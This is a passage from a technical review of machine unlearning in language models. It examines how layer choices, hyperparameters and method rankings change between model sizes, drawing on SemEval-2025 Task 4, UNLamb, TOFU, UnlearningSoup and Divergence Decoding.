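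Wang, Liu and colleagues chose layers based on earlier findings about where models represent meaning, not by searching each model. They used layers 10 to 15 of Phi-1.5 (about 42–63% of its depth) and layers 12 to 18 of both Llama-2-7B and Zephyr-7B (about 38–56%). In effect, they chose layers by relative depth, but about twice as deep as Li and colleagues' layer.

They tested the choice only on Phi-1.5, with the 1% forget set of TOFU:

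| Layers edited | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE, forget set | ROUGE, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 0.029 | 0.458 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| 10–15 | 0.054 | 0.520 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| 18–23 | 0.006 | 0.517 | 0.66 | 0.92 |

Applying UUE to early layers caused more damage, probably because every later layer receives the altered output. Applying it to late layers removed less of the target text. Only the middle range exceeded the 0.05 threshold for forget quality, and only narrowly. Its forget-set ROUGE was below the retrained model's 0.44. These results support using middle layers for UUE on Phi-1.5, but they are weaker evidence for RMU, which uses a different loss and changes the original weights.

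Wang, Liu and colleagues also ran UUE on Llama-3-8B and Yi-34B but do not report which layers they edited, so these runs cannot show whether the middle range carries over. In Yi-34B, UUE reduced biology accuracy from 75.3% to 45.2% and cyber accuracy from 49.7% to 27.4%, with MMLU at 71.0%. That biology score is lower than the 51.2% they report for RMU on the same model, but Li and colleagues had reached 30.7% with RMU at almost the same MMLU score (70.6%). UUE therefore left much more biology knowledge in the model than RMU did in its best result, and without the layer numbers it is impossible to tell whether a poor choice of layers was the reason.

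## The same methods run on a small and a larger model

Comparing results across model sizes is hard when different groups use different data, scores and tuning. A 2025 competition avoided much of this problem by running submissions on a 1B and a 7B model from the same family, with the same texts and almost the same scoring.

### SemEval-2025 Task 4

*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes an unlearning competition that drew over 100 submissions from 24 teams. The organisers fine-tuned OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters to memorise 1,387 short documents: invented stories, invented biographies with details such as phone numbers, and real biographies from Wikipedia. Half of the documents formed the forget set and half the retain set. Teams submitted code rather than models, and the organisers ran it on documents the teams had not seen.

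The final score is the mean of three numbers between 0 and 1:

- The task aggregate is the harmonic mean of 12 scores. They cover each kind of document, sentence completion and question answering, and the forget and retain sets. Forget-set scores count in reverse, so 1 means that the model reproduced nothing. A single score near 0 makes the whole aggregate low.
- The membership score is 1 − 2|AUC − 0.5|. The AUC measures how well an attacker can use the model's loss to tell forget-set biographies from similar ones it never saw, and 0.5 is random guessing. An AUC of 0.9 means that the model still knows the texts too well, and 0.1 means that it predicts them suspiciously badly. Both give a score of 0.2.
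- The third number is accuracy on MMLU.

At 7B, the organisers disqualified submissions with an MMLU accuracy below 0.371, three quarters of the original model's. They set no such limit at 1B, where the original model's accuracy was close to chance.

They also ran four standard methods as baselines: gradient ascent, gradient difference, gradient ascent with a penalty for diverging from the original model, and NPO. They trained both models with the same learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, 10 epochs and a batch size of 32. The 7B model forgot too much and the 1B model too little. This is direct evidence that settings don't transfer across sizes, and it agrees with the GPT-Neo experiments, in which the smallest model needed the most updates at a fixed learning rate. But OLMo 7B had gone through instruction training and OLMo 1B had not, so size was not the only difference.

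*SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Agrawal and Huang, 2025) lists the baseline scores for the 7B model. Gradient ascent had a task aggregate of 0 and an MMLU accuracy of 0.269, but a membership score of 0.912. Its final score of 0.394 was higher than the fourth-place team's 0.376. NPO's MMLU accuracy stayed above the limit, at 0.463, but its task aggregate was 0.021.

The table gives the top five teams at each size, plus one disqualified entry.

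| Team | Model | Rank | Final score | Task aggregate | Membership | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 7B | 1 | 0.706 | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 |
| | 1B | 1 | 0.688 | 0.964 | 0.857 | 0.242 |
| ZJUKLAB | 7B | 2 | 0.487 | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 |
| | 1B | 5 | 0.483 | 0.915 | 0.292 | 0.243 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 7B | 4 | 0.376 | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 |
| | 1B | 4 | 0.485 | 0.412 | 0.793 | 0.250 |
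| SHA256 | 7B | disqualified | 0.711 | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 |
| | 1B | 2 | 0.652 | 0.973 | 0.741 | 0.243 |
| YNU | 7B | 3 | 0.470 | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 |
| iShumei-Chinchunmei | 7B | 5 | 0.326 | 0.496 | 0 | 0.481 |
| Atyaephyra | 1B | 3 | 0.586 | 0.887 | 0.622 | 0.248 |

AILS-NTUA came first at both sizes with similar scores. The team ran gradient difference through LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. It mixed small chunks of the forget set with a larger sample of retain texts. The 7B model's MMLU score still fell from 0.494 to 0.443, and the model produced garbage for some prompts. Ramakrishna and colleagues don't say whether the team used the same settings for both models, so this is good evidence that the method transfers but not necessarily that its settings do.

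Atyaephyra is missing from the 7B list because a bug in its code made it stop early at 7B. The team fixed the bug before the 1B runs.

### Layers chosen on the 1B model

Dosajh and Sanghi (2025), in *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, used Adaptive RMU, which scales RMU's target with the length of each hidden state. They lacked the computing power to experiment at 7B, so they tried every group of three consecutive layers on the 1B model only. The table gives some of their results, with layers numbered from 0 to 15.

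| Layers (1B) | Task aggregate | Membership | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.547 | 0.062 | 0.244 | 0.284 |
| 5–7 | 0.637 | 0.357 | 0.262 | 0.419 |
| 10–12 | 0.282 | 0.279 | 0.243 | 0.268 |
| 12–14 | 0.565 | 0.835 | 0.261 | 0.554 |
| 13–15 | 0.538 | 0.747 | 0.258 | 0.515 |

Layers 12 to 14 ranked first overall because of their membership score, although layers 5 to 7 had the best task aggregate of any group. In the 7B model, which has 32 layers, the team used layers 24 to 26. Layer 12 of 16 and layer 24 of 32 are both three quarters of the way up, so the team in effect kept the same relative depth.

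The team came fourth at both sizes, but the 7B result was clearly weaker. The task aggregate was similar, while the membership score, which the team had used to choose the layers, fell from 0.793 to 0.256. The 7B model still answered 58% of the questions about forget-set stories. On the invented biographies, it answered no questions about forget-set people, but also only 17% of those about retain-set people. These biographies all contain the same kinds of details, so RMU may have failed to separate the two sets. Dang and colleagues had similar trouble when their retain texts resembled the forget set.

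Dosajh and Sanghi could place fourth at 7B with such a result because most teams had membership scores close to 0. They tested no other layers at 7B, so their result can't show whether relative depth was a better guide than the layer number.

### A 7B model that lost its general knowledge

Agrawal and Huang first looked for the layers that store facts. They added noise to the name in a question, which made the model answer wrongly, and then restored the original hidden states at one position and layer at a time. In both the 1B and 7B models, restoring hidden states in layers 0 to 5 brought back the right answer. They therefore trained only these six layers, which make up 38% of the layers in the 1B model and 19% in the 7B model.

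Their loss is gradient difference with a retain weight that they recalculate after each epoch:

$$\alpha = 0.3 \times 6^{\Delta L} + 0.8, \quad \text{kept between 1.2 and 2.8}$$

where ΔL is the rise in the retain loss since the first epoch. With no rise α is 1.2, and a rise of about 1.06 brings it to the maximum.

Unlearning worked almost equally well at both sizes, with task aggregates of 0.973 and 0.964. But at 7B, MMLU fell 46%, from 0.509 to 0.275, which disqualified the method. Its final score of 0.711 would otherwise have been the highest.

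Agrawal and Huang think the 7B model trained for too many steps. The private dataset was about twice as large as the public one, so the same number of epochs meant about twice as many updates, and they suggest larger models need fewer. Their tests on the public data partly support this. After eight epochs on layers 0 to 5, the 7B model's MMLU score was 0.410, or 0.477 when they trained only the feedforward parts of those layers. Training on the public data therefore also did some damage, but much less than training on the larger private dataset.

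The changing retain weight α probably did little to prevent this, because it depends only on the retain-set loss. The high task aggregate means the model still reproduced the retain texts well, so α could stay low while it lost unrelated knowledge.

It is also unclear whether the 1B model fared better. Its MMLU score fell only 10%, from about 0.27 to 0.243, but random guessing gives 0.25. The 7B model started 26 points above chance and lost 23 of them, while the 1B model started two points above chance and lost both. The method may have destroyed general knowledge at both sizes, with MMLU able to detect the loss only at 7B.

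### One grid of settings at both sizes

Sun and Li (2025) ran much the same grid of settings on both models in *iShumei-Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 4*. Their forget loss is 1/L, where L is the ordinary next-token loss on the forget set. It approaches 0 as L rises, so it is bounded below, unlike the loss in gradient ascent. Its gradient is the gradient of L multiplied by −1/L². This factor is 100 in magnitude when L is 0.1 and 4 when L is 0.5, so the loss gives the most weight to the text that the model predicts best.

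They alternated training on this loss with ordinary training on the retain set, and split long answers into shorter pieces. The table shows the results of this method on the public data.

| Learning rate | Epochs | Membership, 1B | Membership, 7B | MMLU, 1B | MMLU, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 | 0.000 | 0.028 | 0.280 | 0.488 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 | 0.001 | 0.594 | 0.279 | 0.487 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 | 0.135 | 0.131 | 0.272 | 0.498 |
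| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 | 0.215 | 0.712 | 0.270 | 0.476 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 | 0.593 | 0.747 | 0.275 | 0.466 |

With five epochs at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, the membership score barely changed for the 1B model but rose to 0.594 for the 7B model. The 1B model needed ten times the learning rate to reach the same score. After three epochs at the higher rate, however, the two models scored the same, so the difference between sizes does not hold in every setting.

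The difference did more harm without retain-set training and shortened answers. In that setting, five epochs at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ lowered the 7B model's MMLU score to 0.244, while the 1B model's stayed at 0.273. The organisers' baselines, which used other loss functions, had failed in the same way.

Sun and Li's task scores are harder to use. When a model had barely changed, its reported task score was one third of its MMLU score, which suggests that the reported score is already the mean of the task aggregate, the membership score and the MMLU score. If so, the actual task aggregate is about 0.32 for the 1B model after five epochs at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴, and 0.37 for the 7B model with the same settings. For the 7B model at 1 × 10⁻⁵, it is 0, despite the good membership score.

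By the competition's final score, five epochs at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴ was the best setting for this recipe at both sizes. This is some evidence that settings transfer between sizes. But that setting used the highest learning rate and the longest training in the grid, so the optimum for either model could lie outside it.

Scores can also drop sharply with no change in model size. In *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of the 7B model with NPO and two retain losses. One version forgot too much (AUC 0.022) and the other too little (AUC 0.818). After they merged the two sets of LoRA matrices, the resulting model had an almost perfect AUC of 0.501 and a final score of 0.806 on the public data.

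On the private data, the same system got a membership score of 0.048 and a final score of 0.487. Given its task aggregate of 0.944, it had probably forgotten too much again. Xu and colleagues suspect that differences between the datasets caused this. The system did not keep its balance between forgetting too much and too little when the forget set changed, so a poor result on a larger model is not always due to its size.

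MMLU scores also didn't reflect all the damage to their model. The score was still 0.480 on the public-data run, but accuracy on 50 simple general-knowledge questions fell from 0.88 to 0.35. When asked where the Eiffel Tower is, the model answered with a string of sixes.

### UNLamb and three sizes of Llama 3

In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Their benchmark, UNLamb, has about 11,600 questions on real facts. They ranked the facts by the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page and put the least and most popular in separate forget sets.

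Borisiuk and colleagues first trained each model on all the questions for five epochs. They then ran four unlearning methods with LoRA for two epochs at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. They report only one search for these settings, rather than one for each model size, so the three models probably shared them.

The table gives ROUGE on the forget set, followed by ROUGE on the retain set, for forget sets with 10% of the facts.

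| Forget / retain | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rare facts**, before unlearning | 0.16 / 0.13 | 0.21 / 0.34 | 0.97 / 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.02 / 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.63 / 0.87 |
| Gradient difference | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.32 | 0.85 / 0.98 |
| NPO | 0.07 / 0.09 | 0.05 / 0.23 | 0.76 / 0.94 |
| RMU | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.73 / 0.62 |
| **Popular facts**, before unlearning | 0.46 / 0.13 | 0.82 / 0.34 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
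| Gradient ascent | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.19 / 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.33 / 0.12 | 0.53 / 0.32 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| NPO | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.54 / 0.13 | 0.41 / 0.83 |
| RMU | 0.35 / 0.10 | 0.53 / 0.25 | 0.88 / 0.60 |

The two smaller models had barely learned the rare facts, so their low scores after unlearning mean little. The initial training settings did not transfer across model sizes, since the same five epochs taught the 8B model almost everything and the 1B model very little. Borisiuk and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what can be concluded from the smaller models, but they still conclude that larger models have more trouble forgetting popular facts.

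The fairest comparison is between the 3B and 8B models on popular facts, which both knew well. After gradient ascent, the 3B model kept 26% of its original retain score and the 8B model kept 41%. After NPO, they kept 37% and 84%, and the 8B model also forgot more of what it was meant to forget.

On rare facts, gradient ascent removed 76% of the 3B model's forget score but only 35% of the 8B model's. This is the reverse of SemEval, where shared settings were too strong for the larger model. A likely reason is that the 8B model had learned the facts far better, and gradient ascent updates start out small for tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. The SemEval organisers, by contrast, had trained both models to memorise the texts. Whether shared settings are too strong or too weak for the larger model therefore seems to depend on how well each model has learned the forget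 set, as well as on model size.

Borisiuk and colleagues varied the learning rate only at 8B, with a forget set of 15%. The table again gives forget and retain scores.

| Forget / retain, 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rare:** gradient ascent | 0.94 / 0.99 | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.57 / 0.77 | 0.45 / 0.73 |
| NPO | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.32 / 0.49 | 0.05 / 0.19 |
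| RMU | 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.74 / 0.35 |
| **Popular:** gradient ascent | 0.50 / 0.84 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.21 / 0.56 | 0.18 / 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.94 / 0.99 | 0.06 / 0.22 | 0.01 / 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.94 | 0.82 / 0.31 |

For rare facts, gradient ascent was ineffective at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and caused collapse at 2 × 10⁻⁵. Meta's learning rates for originally training Llama 3 8B and 70B also differ by a factor of two. If the right rate for unlearning differs by a similar amount between the two sizes, copying it from one to the other could easily make unlearning ineffective or cause collapse.

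The size of the forget set had a similar effect. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, gradient ascent on rare facts left a retain score of 0.87 with the 10% set and 0 with the 15% set, which takes 1.5 times as many updates.

Gradient difference was less sensitive to the learning rate, but its retain weight λ had to be tuned carefully. On the popular 10% set, increasing λ from 0.2 to 0.4 raised the forget score from 0.38 to 0.92 and the retain score from 0.78 to 0.99. On rare facts, the same change raised the forget score only from 0.74 to 0.80.

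Results also differed between model families. With the same settings and the popular 10% set, gradient ascent lowered the forget score from 1.00 to 0.19 in Llama 8B, but only from 0.91 to 0.85 in Gemma 7B. MMLU was again a poor warning sign, falling by about one point in the Llama run while the retain score fell from 0.99 to 0.41.

### Whether the best method stays the best

Even if settings must change with model size, it would be useful to know whether the best method on a small model is also the best on a large one. But methods are hard to rank when one forgets more and another retains more. On popular facts at 8B, for example, gradient ascent forgot more than NPO (forget scores of 0.19 and 0.41, where lower means more forgetting) but retained less (retain scores of 0.41 and 0.83).

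In their 2024 work on comparing methods, Wang and colleagues introduced a procedure called unlearning with control (UWC) to deal with this. They blend the parameters of the original model, θ₀, with those of the unlearned model, θ:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = (1-w)\,\theta_0 + w\,\theta$$

They look for the largest w at which the blend keeps a target share of the original extraction strength on the retained data, 95% for Phi-1.5 and 90% for Llama-2-7B. They then compare methods only on the forget set.

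On the 5% TOFU forget set, plain gradient ascent lowered Llama's forget and retain scores to 0, so the forget score alone would be misleading. After calibration, the retain score was 0.78 and the forget score was 0.70, compared with a forget score of 0.77 before unlearning. Gradient ascent therefore removed very little when retention was acceptable.

The table gives the calibrated forget scores, where lower is better. KL is gradient ascent with a penalty for diverging from the original model on the retain set, and PO trains the model to answer "I don't know".

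| | 1%, Phi | 1%, Llama | 5%, Phi | 5%, Llama | 10%, Phi | 10%, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.37 | 0.13 | **0.30** | 0.70 | **0.25** | 0.49 |
| Gradient difference | 0.34 | **0.03** | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.49 | **0.10** |
| KL | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.38 | **0.10** | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| PO | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
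| NPO | **0.13** | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

The top-ranked method differs between the two models on all three sets. The rank correlation between the models' rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.26 with the 1% set, 0.14 with the 5% set and 0.37 with the 10% set.

Much of the disagreement comes from gradient ascent, which ranks first on Phi and last on Llama with the 5% set. The other five methods rank in the same order on both models for that set. Wang and colleagues suspect that gradient ascent overfits to the exact wording on Phi. Its score on reworded text supports this, as it fell only from 0.237 before unlearning to 0.235 after.

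These results are weak evidence about the effect of model size, because the models come from different families and Wang and colleagues used a different learning rate and retention target for each. The calibration is also approximate. With the 5% set on Phi, the calibrated models' retain scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.45, so small differences between methods may mean nothing.

### How the choice of configuration changes the ranking

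For most methods, Wang and colleagues used the same retain weight for both models and all three forget sets. The weight was 2 for gradient difference, 10 for KL and 20 for NPO. Their tuning results show that this choice favoured some methods over others. The next table compares the shared retain weight with the best one for each model, again using calibrated forget scores on the 5% set.

| | Phi, shared | Phi, best | Llama, shared | Llama, best |
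|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (no retain weight) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gradient difference | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| KL | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| NPO | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The best method differs between the two model sizes whether the weights are shared or chosen for each model. With the shared weights, gradient ascent does best on Phi and KL does best on Llama. With the best weight for each model, KL does best on Phi and NPO does best on Llama. Choosing the best weight has its own weakness, because picking the lowest of eight noisy scores favors scores that are low by chance.

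The best weights did not carry over well either. With the 10% set, the best KL weight was 4 on Phi, with a forget score of 0.24, and 10 on Llama, with a score of 0.28. Exchanging the two weights would have given 0.49 on Phi and 0.48 on Llama.

OpenUnlearning's ranking depends even more on the rule. Dorna and colleagues scored eight methods on TOFU for memorisation, privacy and utility, and combined the three scores with a harmonic mean. The memorisation score is higher when the model shows less of the forget-set knowledge. The privacy score is higher when membership attacks on the model give results closer to those on the retrained model. The utility score includes fluency.

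They chose each method's configuration without the privacy score, because computing it requires a retrained model and suitable unseen texts, which users rarely have. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their published scores. One is an ordinary mean, as SemEval used, and the other is a harmonic mean that excludes the privacy score.

| | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility | Published ranking score | Ordinary mean | Without privacy |
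|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | **0.53** | **0.65** | 0.48 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
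| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.59 | **0.87** |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.47 |

Gradient difference is last in the published ranking, second by the ordinary mean, and first when privacy is left out of the score. Leaving out privacy also moves SimNPO from first to sixth and puts six of the eight methods above the retrained model, which is supposed to be the ideal.

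Choosing configurations only by memorisation and utility therefore favours those that forget too much. Some of the privacy scores near 0 may come from this selection rule rather than the methods, since a gentler configuration among the 27 trials might have scored better. Dorna and colleagues also warn that how models are selected during tuning can change the ranking considerably.

SemEval's 7B ranking also depends on how the three scores are averaged. With a harmonic mean, Mr. Snuffleupagus would move from fourth to second among the top five, and ZJUKLAB would fall from second to fourth because of its low membership score (0.048).

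## Ways to avoid retuning for every model size

The best settings, and sometimes the best method, differ between smaller and larger models, so the safest approach is to search again at every size. Several techniques reduce that work, either by scaling the settings with model size or by doing the unlearning on a smaller model.

### The cost of a search

*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a fairly small grid for RMU on a 7B and an 8B model. The grid combines three retain weights (100, 1,000 and 10,000), three steering coefficients (5, 50 and 500) and two training lengths (50 and 100 steps), for a total of 18 runs. Using four random seeds to sample the forget set raises the total to 72 runs for each model and forget set. The layers and the learning rate stay fixed.

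A rough estimate of the training compute needs a few assumptions:

- Each step uses four forget texts and four retain texts of 512 tokens.
- The forget texts go through the model once. The retain texts go through both the model and its frozen copy.
- A forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token. A backward pass takes four, but only in the three trained layers.

On these assumptions, 18 runs take about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations at 7B and 1.2 × 10¹⁸ at 70B, or about 5 minutes and 50 minutes on a GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The operation count grows slightly less than tenfold because three layers are a smaller share of a deeper model.

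Evaluation probably takes more resources than training. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so at 100 tokens per question, a single evaluation processes more than twice as many tokens as a 100-step run. Zhu and colleagues therefore used a shortened MMLU during the search and ran the full version only on the three best configurations.

A 70B model may also need a larger grid. Yi-34B's hidden states started to change only after about 200 steps, so 100 steps could be too few. Trying four layers and making each run four times as long would multiply the training time by 16, to about 14 hours on the same GPU. Memory is another obstacle, since two copies of a 70B model at two bytes per parameter take up 280 GB, compared with 28 GB at 7B.

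Methods that update every parameter need much more compute and memory. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven tuning runs of NPO on TOFU took 3.7 GPU-hours at 3B and 8.4 at 8B. If the time keeps growing in proportion to model size, the same search would take about 74 GPU-hours at 70B. Memory is again the larger problem, because ordinary training with AdamW needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.1 TB for a 70B model. *UCD* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson, 2025) describes existing weight-changing methods as infeasible for Llama-2-70B even on eight H200 GPUs, which have 1.1 TB of memory in total.

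Researchers still mostly search for settings separately for each method. *Forget What Comes Next* (November 2026) tunes the learning rate and the loss settings of every method it compares. Yüce and colleagues retuned only the learning rate at 8B. They also used extraction strength to choose settings on TOFU, because one final evaluation pass with a language model as judge cost about $180.

### Scaling the learning rate with width

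Maximal update parametrization (μP) is a set of rules for training models of different widths with the same learning rate. It corrects for the tendency of Adam-type optimisers to change a layer's output more per step when the layer is wider. If each input to a layer is about 1 and the learning rate is 10⁻⁴, one step moves the output by up to 0.1 in a layer with 1,000 inputs, but by up to 0.4 in a layer with 4,000.

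μP corrects this by dividing the learning rate of the hidden layers by the width. It also scales the variance of the random starting weights. According to *Maximal Update Parametrization and Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer for Fourier Neural Operators* (2025), training then behaves consistently across sizes, so the best settings for a small model also suit a large one. For example, if a hidden-layer rate of 10⁻³ is best at width 512, μP gives 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ at width 4,096. Meta's rates for the original training of Llama 3 follow a similar pattern, as they roughly halve each time the width doubles, although Meta may have chosen them for other reasons.

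*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) compares this approach with searching directly on models of a single width. In the limit of large compute budgets, searching on a narrow model and transferring the result never does worse, provided that the settings don't depend on width and performance clearly drops as they move away from their best values.

μP may not work as well for unlearning, for several reasons:

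- It assumes random starting weights with a chosen variance, whereas unlearning starts from trained weights. The 8B and 70B versions of a model usually come from separate training runs, so nothing guarantees that their weights are related in the way μP requires.
- The original method covered only width, although later work extended it to depth, as *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes.
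- In pretraining, a lower loss is generally better at every size. In unlearning, the lowest forget loss means overshooting, and the right amount of change depends on how well each model has learned the forget set.

One point in its favour is that unlearning runs are short, because the same work on pretraining reports that transfer works mainly early in training and needs weight decay adjustments to last longer.

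No published work seems to test μP for unlearning. The closest case is *μpscaling small models* (2026), which widens a trained small model, adds noise to its weights and continues training. The best settings generally carried over between widths, with both plain gradient descent and AdamW. Transfer can therefore work when training starts from trained weights, but in these experiments the wide model's weights come directly from the narrow one's.

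Yüce and colleagues' learning rates offer a weak, indirect check on μP. Their 8B Llama model is twice as wide as their 1B model, so μP would halve the rate for the hidden layers. Only two of the nine methods ended with a lower rate for the 8B model, and the reductions were 25% and 33%. However, the models also differ in depth, and there were too few trials to locate the best rate precisely.

Even if μP worked here, it would remove only the search over the learning rate. The user would still have to choose the training length, retain weight, steering coefficient and layer.

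### Settings that adjust to the model

Other methods replace a fixed value with one measured in the model. Adaptive RMU scales its target with the hidden state's norm, and MASC uses a stopping rule to set the training length. Choosing layers by relative depth is similar, but it only narrows down which layers to try.

*GROM* (2026) uses a formula to calculate a single edit to the model, so it has no learning rate or training length to tune. It sets its penalty on the edit's size relative to the scale of the data, so only the ratio between the retain and forget weights matters. Varying the penalty's scale from 0.001 to 0.1 changed the final score by 0.005, less than the difference between random seeds.

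The user still has to choose the edit's strength and width and the retain weight. Setting the retain weight to 0 reduced model utility to 0. The penalty's scale probably doesn't need retuning at another model size, but the test provides no evidence that this is also true of the edit strength or the retain weight.

### UnlearningSoup

UnlearningSoup adjusts the strength of unlearning after training by mixing the weights of the original model with those of an unlearned model. Wang and colleagues mixed weights in the same way to compare methods at equal retention. If training moved the weights in the right direction but 1.5 times too far, giving the unlearned model a 2/3 share of the mixture would undo the excess. Mixing can therefore partly correct a learning rate that was too high or a run that was too long.

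Yang and colleagues judge each mixture by its extraction strength (ES) on the two sets:

$$DS = 100\sqrt{ES_{\text{forget}}^2 + (1 - ES_{\text{retain}})^2}$$

Lower is better. A model with scores of 0.1 on the forget set and 0.7 on the retain set gets 31.6. The main version, EfficientSoup, works as follows:

1. Run unlearning twice from the original model. By default, the two runs differ only in their random seed and use the settings recommended for the method.
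2. Mix the original model with the better of the two unlearned models. Search for the best t by repeatedly narrowing the range, and keep the best mixture found.
3. Mix that result with the second unlearned model in the same way.

This takes two training runs and about eight quick evaluations on TOFU, while the ordinary search takes seven training runs. A second version, PerformanceSoup, improves the final model but still requires the full search. It adds the models from that search to a weighted average one at a time, giving better models more weight and dropping any that make the result worse.

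Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3 models from 1B to 8B, Qwen2.5 models from 1.5B to 7B, and three other 7B models. The table compares an ordinary search with EfficientSoup on the 10% TOFU forget set. The quality score combines forgetting and retention on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Ordinary search → EfficientSoup | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, quality | 6.1 → 7.4 | 5.6 → 7.8 | 6.2 → 7.2 |
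| Gradient difference, GPU-hours | 1.3 → 0.4 | 2.2 → 0.7 | 4.8 → 1.5 |
| NPO, quality | 5.7 → 7.1 | 6.2 → 7.3 | 6.6 → 6.8 |
| NPO, GPU-hours | 2.4 → 0.7 | 3.7 → 1.1 | 8.4 → 2.5 |
| SimNPO, quality | 6.9 → 7.1 | 7.1 → 7.4 | 7.1 → 7.3 |
| SimNPO, GPU-hours | 1.8 → 0.5 | 3.2 → 1.0 | 6.6 → 2.0 |

The saving is about 70% at every size, as expected when the number of training runs falls from seven to two. The gain in quality is less consistent. For NPO, it fell from 24% at 1B to 3% at 8B, and for Qwen, from 20% at 1.5B to 3% at 7B. Ordinary tuning of NPO already worked better on the larger models, which left less to improve.

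The quality score also makes weak results look better than they are, because the original Llama models score between 5.2 and 5.6 without any unlearning. For gradient difference at 8B, mixing raised a separate score for the language of the answers, also out of 10, only from 0.4 to 2.1, so the answers were still poor.

Yang and colleagues explain the gains by treating the squared deviation score as a bowl-shaped function of the weights. A model's error is then the vector from the ideal weights to its own. For two equally good models, let ρ be the cosine similarity between their errors, measured in a way that accounts for the bowl's shape. The midpoint between their weights has (1 + ρ)/2 times the excess squared score of either model, so averaging halves the excess when the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and brings no improvement when they are identical (ρ = 1).

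This analysis also predicts that the method will fail if both runs forgot too little, because no mixture of them with the original model can forget enough. It predicts failure if a run collapsed too, because moving back towards the original removes the damage and the forgetting together. Settings copied to a 70B model therefore need to make the runs forget moderately more than needed. UnlearningSoup removes most of the search over learning rate, training length and loss weights, but it needs roughly correct starting values.

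Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested larger models. Their seven methods also don't include RMU, so their results don't show that mixing could replace a search over RMU's steering coefficient and layer.

### Divergence Decoding

In Divergence Decoding, the user never trains the large model. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, train two small auxiliary models instead and use them to change the large model's next-token logits while it writes. One small model, p, has learned the forget set and the other, q, has not. The linear version is

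$$\hat\ell = \ell_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(\ell_q - \ell_p)$$

where ℓ stands for a model's logits and α is the strength of the correction, not a retain weight. The difference between the small models estimates how the large model's logits would change if it had never seen the forget set.

Suppose the large model has learned that an invented author was born in Oslo, and only three tokens are possible. The last two columns give the large model's probabilities before and after the correction.

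| Token | Large model's logit | p | q | Corrected logit, α = 1.5 | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| Paris | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| Rome | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

With α = 1, Oslo's probability would be 0.33. On text unrelated to the forget set, p and q should have similar logits, so the correction is small.

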